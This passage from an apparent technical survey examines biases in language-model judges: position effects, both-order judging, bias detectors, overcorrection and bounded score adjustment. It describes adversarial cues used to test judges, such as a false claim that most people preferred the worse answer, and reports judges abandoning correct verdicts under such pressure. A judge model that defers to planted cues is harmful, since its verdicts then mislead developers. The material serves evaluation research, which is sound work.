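The small version scored the better answer higher in 53.8% of the PPE Correctness pairs and gave equal scores in 9.4%. Counting each tie as half right gives it an accuracy of 58.5%, practically the same as the pairwise judge's average of 58.3%, although the pairwise judge got only 43.9% of the pairs right in both orders. For the large judges, the two accuracies are 71.9% and 72.6%. Removing the cue got rid of order-dependent verdicts but left the judge about as good as before at telling answers apart.

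Scoring each answer separately also has drawbacks. Some errors become noticeable only beside a rival answer, as with the maths solution that GPT-OSS-20B accepted until it was shown a different result. The order of the score descriptions in the rubric can also bias the judge. Xu and colleagues had to average over different orders to cancel the judge's bias toward certain positions in the list.

### Judging in both orders

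Developers who want to keep direct comparisons can ask the judge for two verdicts, one with the answers in each order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends the usual rule, which is to accept the verdict if both agree and otherwise record a tie.

Soumik tested this rule by comparing nine strategies on five judges. One was a plain prompt, and the others included asking for step-by-step reasoning, supplying a rubric with five criteria, and combining reasoning, the rubric and both answer orders. The table gives the change in agreement with the correct label, in percentage points, relative to the plain prompt. MT-Bench has human verdicts on ordinary answers, while LLMBar has adversarial pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

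| Judge | MT-Bench, both orders | MT-Bench, reasoning | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, both orders | LLMBar, reasoning | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −7.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 | +7.2 | +11.5 | −4.0 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −11.1 | +3.0 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | +1.0 | +4.5 | −6.5 | +4.0 | −13.0 |
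| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 | +2.0 | +7.5 | −1.5 | +3.0 | +1.0 |

Using both orders lowered every judge's accuracy on LLMBar. The losses of 6.5 to 11.1 points for Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were statistically significant. Soumik concludes that developers should avoid the procedure on such data.

The losses come largely from the scoring, though. LLMBar has no ties, so a recorded tie always counts as wrong, and a verdict counts as right only if the judge was right in both orders. Apart from chance differences between runs, the rule cannot score higher than a single verdict on such a set. On MT-Bench, the scoring helps the rule because 24% of the human labels are ties. GPT-4o declared 14 ties in 400 comparisons with the plain prompt and 83 with both orders, so some of the new ties were bound to match the human labels.

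The procedure loses some verdicts, but those that remain are more trustworthy. J1's large judge gave the same verdict in both orders on about 77% of the PPE Correctness pairs and was right on 79% of these, compared with 73% of all its single verdicts. Whether this improvement justifies losing the other verdicts depends on how the results are used. In a ranking, a tie gives each model half a win, which is the same as averaging two opposite verdicts. But a tie doesn't help a developer choose which of two answers to release.

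Soumik calls position bias negligible in all five judges because they hardly favoured either position when shown two identical answers. This was an easy test, since the judges could declare a tie. The extra ties on MT-Bench show that order still mattered when the answers differed. In *BayesJudge*, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second summary, so some newer judges still have the bias.

### Sending a suspect verdict back

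A judge can also re-examine a case when its verdict changes with the order of the answers. In *Becoming Experienced Judges*, Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 compare two answers to a question about an image, once in each order. When the verdicts disagreed, the model wrote criteria for that case and judged it again. It also kept notes on what it had learned and used them to write criteria for later cases.

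On one benchmark of 1,247 pairs, the share judged correctly in both orders rose from 52.9% to 64.8%, while the share judged wrongly in both rose only from 27.2% to 29.2%. This is a better trade-off than J1's consistency reward achieved, perhaps because new criteria give the judge a basis for deciding. The method used 3.9 times as much text as a single verdict, while a majority vote of five used 5 times as much and reached only 53.7%.

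This method rechecks a verdict only when it changes with the order of the answers, so it catches undecided verdicts but misses the confident mistakes that a strong but wrong rule produces. For example, it never rechecks a judge that rejects an angry answer in both orders.

Yang and colleagues trained a separate model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, to catch some biases in a judge's verdicts. It takes the question, the answers and the verdict as input, writes an analysis and classifies the verdict as biased or unbiased. If it classifies the verdict as biased, the judge is given the analysis and decides again, and the cycle can repeat.

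They built a test for each of four biases:

- For length, the right answer to a maths problem was cut to its final number, while the wrong answer kept its full working.
- For position, the two answers swapped places.
- For majority opinion, a note claimed that 90% of people preferred the worse answer.
- For tone, the right option in a science question sounded sad or frustrated and the wrong ones cheerful.

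A verdict counted as biased if the judge was right without the cue and wrong with it. A larger model wrote analyses of such cases, and the detector learned from the 1,670 analyses whose conclusions matched this label.

With the 8-billion-parameter detector, the average accuracy of eight judges rose by 37.2 points on length, 9.9 on majority opinion and 8.5 on tone. The share of pairs they judged correctly in both orders rose by 7.2 points on the position test. The published average accuracy gain of 18.5 points excludes position and comes mostly from the length test.

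Some of this gain has nothing to do with bias. Llama 3.1 8B went from 20% to 92% on the length test, but only 44% of the pairs were right both without the cue and with the cue and detector. The other 48% were right with the detector, but the judge had got them wrong even before the answer was shortened. The detector must have helped it solve those problems, which is useful but different from cancelling a cue. On majority opinion, less than half of the average gain came from restoring verdicts that had been right without the note.

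Explaining the bias improved accuracy more than only warning about it. On the length test, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.4% with only a warning that its verdict was biased, and to 91.2% when the warning came with an explanation of why. This fits the idea that a judge needs specific information about its error to correct it, and that a warning alone provides little.

The gains were much smaller outside the detector's own test sets. On LLMBar and JudgeBench, the 8-billion-parameter version improved average accuracy by 1 to 2 points, and the 14-billion-parameter version by 5 to 11. The smaller version also made some results worse. For example, Llama 3.1 405B fell from 80.7% to 74.1% on the length test built from JudgeBench. The detector works by prompting judges to reconsider, so it relies on the same tendency to defer that led Brown and colleagues' judges to abandon correct verdicts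 in response to a false note. A mistake by the detector can therefore lead a judge to change a correct verdict to a wrong one.

### When a remedy becomes a new rule

In Yang and colleagues' training data, the longer answer and the majority's choice were always wrong, so a detector could score well on similar data by flagging every verdict for the longer answer. To check for this, they trained a second detector on the labels alone, without the analyses used to train the first, and tested both on problems where the longer answer was always right. The detector trained on analyses remained accurate, while the label-only detector's accuracy fell to zero because it had learned to treat verdicts for the longer answer as biased. That rule was wrong, but it appeared to work as long as the test resembled the training data.

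Prompts can also make judges overcorrect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises telling judges to penalise unnecessary length, or cutting answers to a fixed length. This advice might have suited GPT-3.5 Turbo. Judges in 2026 already tend to mark down padded answers even when they are better, and telling them to penalise length could make this overcorrection worse. Cutting answers may also remove the part that made a fuller answer better.

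A remedy for one cue can strengthen another. In Soumik's tests, asking for reasoning lowered Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. But the combined strategy, the most successful on MT-Bench, moved four of the five judges towards longer answers on pairs where the extra length added no facts, possibly because its rubric includes completeness and depth of reasoning, two more criteria under which a judge can reward elaboration. Claude went from −0.12 to +0.14 and Llama from +0.44 to +0.56. With 50 pairs, no single change is certain.

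*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) tries to prevent overcorrection through the reward. A correct answer earns 1, following a wrong cue loses 0.5, and rejecting a cue that happens to be right loses 0.3. The last penalty discourages rejecting every cue, but it is the smaller of the two because the designers consider resisting a wrong cue more important. The reward therefore still slightly favors rejecting cues. If a model cannot tell two options apart and the cue is right half the time, always rejecting it earns 0.35 on average and always following it earns 0.25.

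### A limit on how far scores can move

Bias-bounded evaluation leaves the judge's rules alone and adjusts its scores. Feuer and colleagues first measure how much the scores change when they alter an answer in ways that should not matter, such as its formatting. They then shrink all scores towards a central value and add random noise. If D is the set of answers, D′ the same set with one randomly chosen alteration, and M the adjusted scores, the method guarantees that

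Pr(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ.

Alterations of the kind tested will rarely change the scores by more than τ. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the adjusted scores of four judges still had a 61% to 99% correlation with the original rankings.

The guarantee holds only for that set of answers and the kinds of alteration tested. It covers an unknown bias if that bias has no larger an effect than the measured ones, but nobody can confirm this for a bias they have not found. It also assumes the measured sensitivity is accurate, although that measurement comes from a limited sample of alterations.

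The guarantee also doesn't cover accuracy. It comes mostly from shrinking the scores, since the proof allows any amount of noise up to a maximum, including almost none. For τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the typical change must be below about 0.035, so a judge whose scores typically change by 0.35 needs them shrunk to about a tenth of their original spread. Shrinking every score by the same factor keeps their order, so if a fake citation has put the wrong answer ahead, it stays ahead by a smaller margin unless the noise happens to reverse the two.
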